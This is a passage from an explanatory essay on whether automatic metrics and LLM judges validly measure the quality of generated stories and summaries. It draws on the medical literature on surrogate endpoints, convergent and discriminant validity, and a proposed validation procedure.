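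The quality of the systems is a particular concern for stories. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) called for metrics that work regardless of the system and the data. According to Oliva and colleagues, the word-based metrics in that paper could identify poor outputs but had trouble telling medium ones from good ones. Such a metric becomes less useful as poor outputs disappear. Machine stories from 2020 commonly had broken plots and repeated sentences, and a metric that detects these flaws will have much less to detect in stories by current models.

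A team that moves to a new model or genre can fairly easily check whether a metric's correlation with human ratings still holds, by having people rate a sample of the new texts and recalculating it. If the metric has failed badly, this takes much less work than the original validation, since a small sample is enough to reveal a large drop.

### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Researchers testing a drug often can't wait years to see whether it prolongs life, so they measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. Reiter compares using BLEU to judging an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood.

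Improving a surrogate can make the outcome it predicts worse, as happened in a famous trial of heart drugs. Among people who have survived a heart attack, frequent extra heartbeats are a risk factor for sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) found that 7.7% of those on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo.

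Fleming and DeMets (1996) wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They required a treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition than a correlation between surrogate and outcome.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows that a measure can meet one of these two conditions without meeting the other. Breast cancer patients whose tumours disappeared completely under drug treatment before surgery later had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of patients whose tumours did not (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

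One explanation is confounding. Patients with milder disease tend to do better on both measures, which creates a correlation between patients even if a treatment's effects on the two are unrelated. Treatments can also affect survival in other ways, such as through toxicity. And doctors may treat patients more aggressively when the tumour remains, which narrows the difference in survival.

Confounding has a close parallel in writing. A capable model may write better stories and also use phrasing closer to that of human writers, so overlap and ratings rise together across models. If a developer then adds stock phrases from human stories to a weak model's output, its score rises but its plots stay the same. (Training a model on a metric is an intervention of this kind.)

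A metric can rank two systems in the wrong order even if its scores correlate perfectly with human ratings within each system. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) makes this argument with a diagram, and it also applies to stories. Suppose the human rating of every story is 5 times its metric score for an old system and 8 times its metric score for a new one. Within each system the correlation is 1. If the old system averages 0.6 on the metric and the new one 0.5, the metric ranks the old system higher, but people rate it 3.0 and the new one 4.0. This error couldn't happen if a given score meant the same quality for both systems. In medicine this condition is called the Prentice criterion, and XCOMET failed to meet it.

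Some surrogates work well. For one type of early breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues report that a treatment's effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. Using the surrogate could halve the time a trial takes. But a surrogate that works for one kind of treatment may not work for another. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart disease, while hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol but increases cardiac events. A surrogate can also become less accurate over time. In an early set of trials in advanced colorectal cancer, the effect on survival without progression explained 98% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. In a later set it explained 46%, possibly because doctors had more effective drugs to give after the disease progressed.

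Reiter judges BLEU by thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments, counting correlations of at least 0.85 as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium. According to *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, the institute formally set these thresholds for correlations between treatment effects. A correlation across individual texts is more like one across individual patients, to which the thresholds don't formally apply. A correlation across systems is closer to one between treatment effects because it compares the results of different ways of building a system, but nobody assigned those differences at random or introduced them one at a time.

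### Convergent and discriminant validity

Xiao and colleagues look for two patterns in ratings that psychologists call convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same quality. Discriminant validity, which Xiao and colleagues call divergent, is weaker agreement between measures of different qualities. A multitrait-multimethod table shows both sets of correlations side by side.

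Xiao and colleagues made such a table for news summaries by 17 systems. Three experts had rated the summaries on four qualities, including consistency, which means agreement with the facts in the article. In the simplified version below, the figures in bold are average Kendall correlations between different experts' ratings of the same quality. The other figures are average correlations between one expert's ratings of two different qualities.

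| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.76** | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Consistency | | **0.74** | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Fluency | | | **0.52** | 0.55 |
| Relevance | | | | **0.76** |

The consistency ratings look sound, because each expert's ratings correlated far more strongly with other experts' consistency ratings than with that expert's own ratings of any other quality. Coherence and relevance are harder to separate. The fluency ratings are the weakest, since they correlated slightly more strongly with the same expert's relevance ratings than with other experts' fluency ratings. However, that difference is only 0.03, which is meaningless with only 17 systems.

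The same test exposed a problem with G-Eval, a method that prompts GPT-4 to rate one quality at a time. Its coherence score had a correlation of 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and relevance. Someone who checked only the first figure would have called it a decent measure of coherence. SummaQA, an older metric, tracked only the consistency ratings. Xiao and colleagues prefer it as a measure of consistency for that reason, although G-Eval's consistency score correlated slightly more strongly with those ratings. They also warn that flaws in expert ratings can carry over into any metric that researchers train or validate on them.

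When two qualities correlate highly, as they do across HANNA's systems, the measurement may be at fault, or the same systems may be good at both. Only texts that are good in one respect and bad in the other can show which explanation is correct.

Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to test seven LLM judges in four domains. Some edits changed only the style. Others made a claim go further than its evidence, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a statement about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits mattered. The judges' thresholds were set so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit. On average, 94.5% did, but only 31.9% of verdicts changed after an edit that should have changed them. The judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it sound more certain. Judging scientific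 claims is very different from judging stories, but the result shows that a stable judge can still miss most of the changes it is supposed to detect.

A discriminant test for a reference-based story metric could start by checking whether the metric correlates more strongly with quality ratings than with word count, the number of names shared with the reference, or the number of words copied from the prompt.

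### What a fuller validation would contain

A score is valid only for a particular use. Xiao and colleagues take this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that researchers validate the conclusions they draw from a test, not the test itself. BLEU can be valid for discarding broken translation systems without being valid for choosing a story.

Suppose a team wants to use a metric to decide whether each change to its story generator is an improvement. Its validation could proceed as follows:

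1. The team lists what readers value in these stories and checks how much of it the metric could detect at all. Ryan and colleagues call this content validity. BLEU does badly here, since nothing in its formula refers to plot or character.
2. It makes a dozen changes of the kind it expects to make later, such as new training data or a different sampling method. It includes one that only makes the stories longer.
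3. For each change, readers from the intended audience compare old and new stories for the same prompts, without knowing which is which. They judge several qualities separately.
4. The team correlates the change in the metric's average with the change in readers' judgments, and looks for kinds of change that the metric consistently overrates.
5. It repeats the test on a newer model and another genre that played no part in choosing the metric.

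This would be expensive. Even with 12 changes, a correlation of 0.9 in the fourth step would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.97. None of the story studies described above carried out all the steps.

### When prediction is enough

A modest use may not require such a programme. Suppose an online bookshop's system writes two blurbs for each novel, and the shop wants to show the one that more customers will click on. It has records of thousands of earlier choices by similar customers. If a formula predicts those choices well, the shop doesn't need to know why. If the formula works because customers like longer blurbs, the shop should show the longer blurb. It also doesn't matter whether the formula favours some systems over others, because the shop has only one.

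Ryan and colleagues combine metrics using a regression that gives each component the weight that best predicts human feedback. The method needs fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, its Kendall correlation with people's verdicts on product descriptions was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary LLM judge. They also report that using one of their metrics to improve a system worked as well as using a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check for a correct result. A metric that predicts human feedback can therefore sometimes remain useful when a system is optimized for it. But prediction was weak on some tasks. The correlation was 0.15 for accepted and rejected code edits, and for travel plans it was 0.37 with Qwen3-32B but −0.03 with GPT-4o mini.

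Imperfect metrics can also be useful for comparing systems. Wei and Jia found that a biased metric can outperform a small human study at this task. Reiter accepts BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers of translation systems weed out bad ideas quickly, but not as the main evidence in a scientific paper.

The bookshop's shortcut is safe only while new blurbs and customers resemble the old ones. If the shop starts rewriting blurbs to raise their predicted score, its records no longer show how customers will react, so it needs to test the rewritten blurbs on customers.
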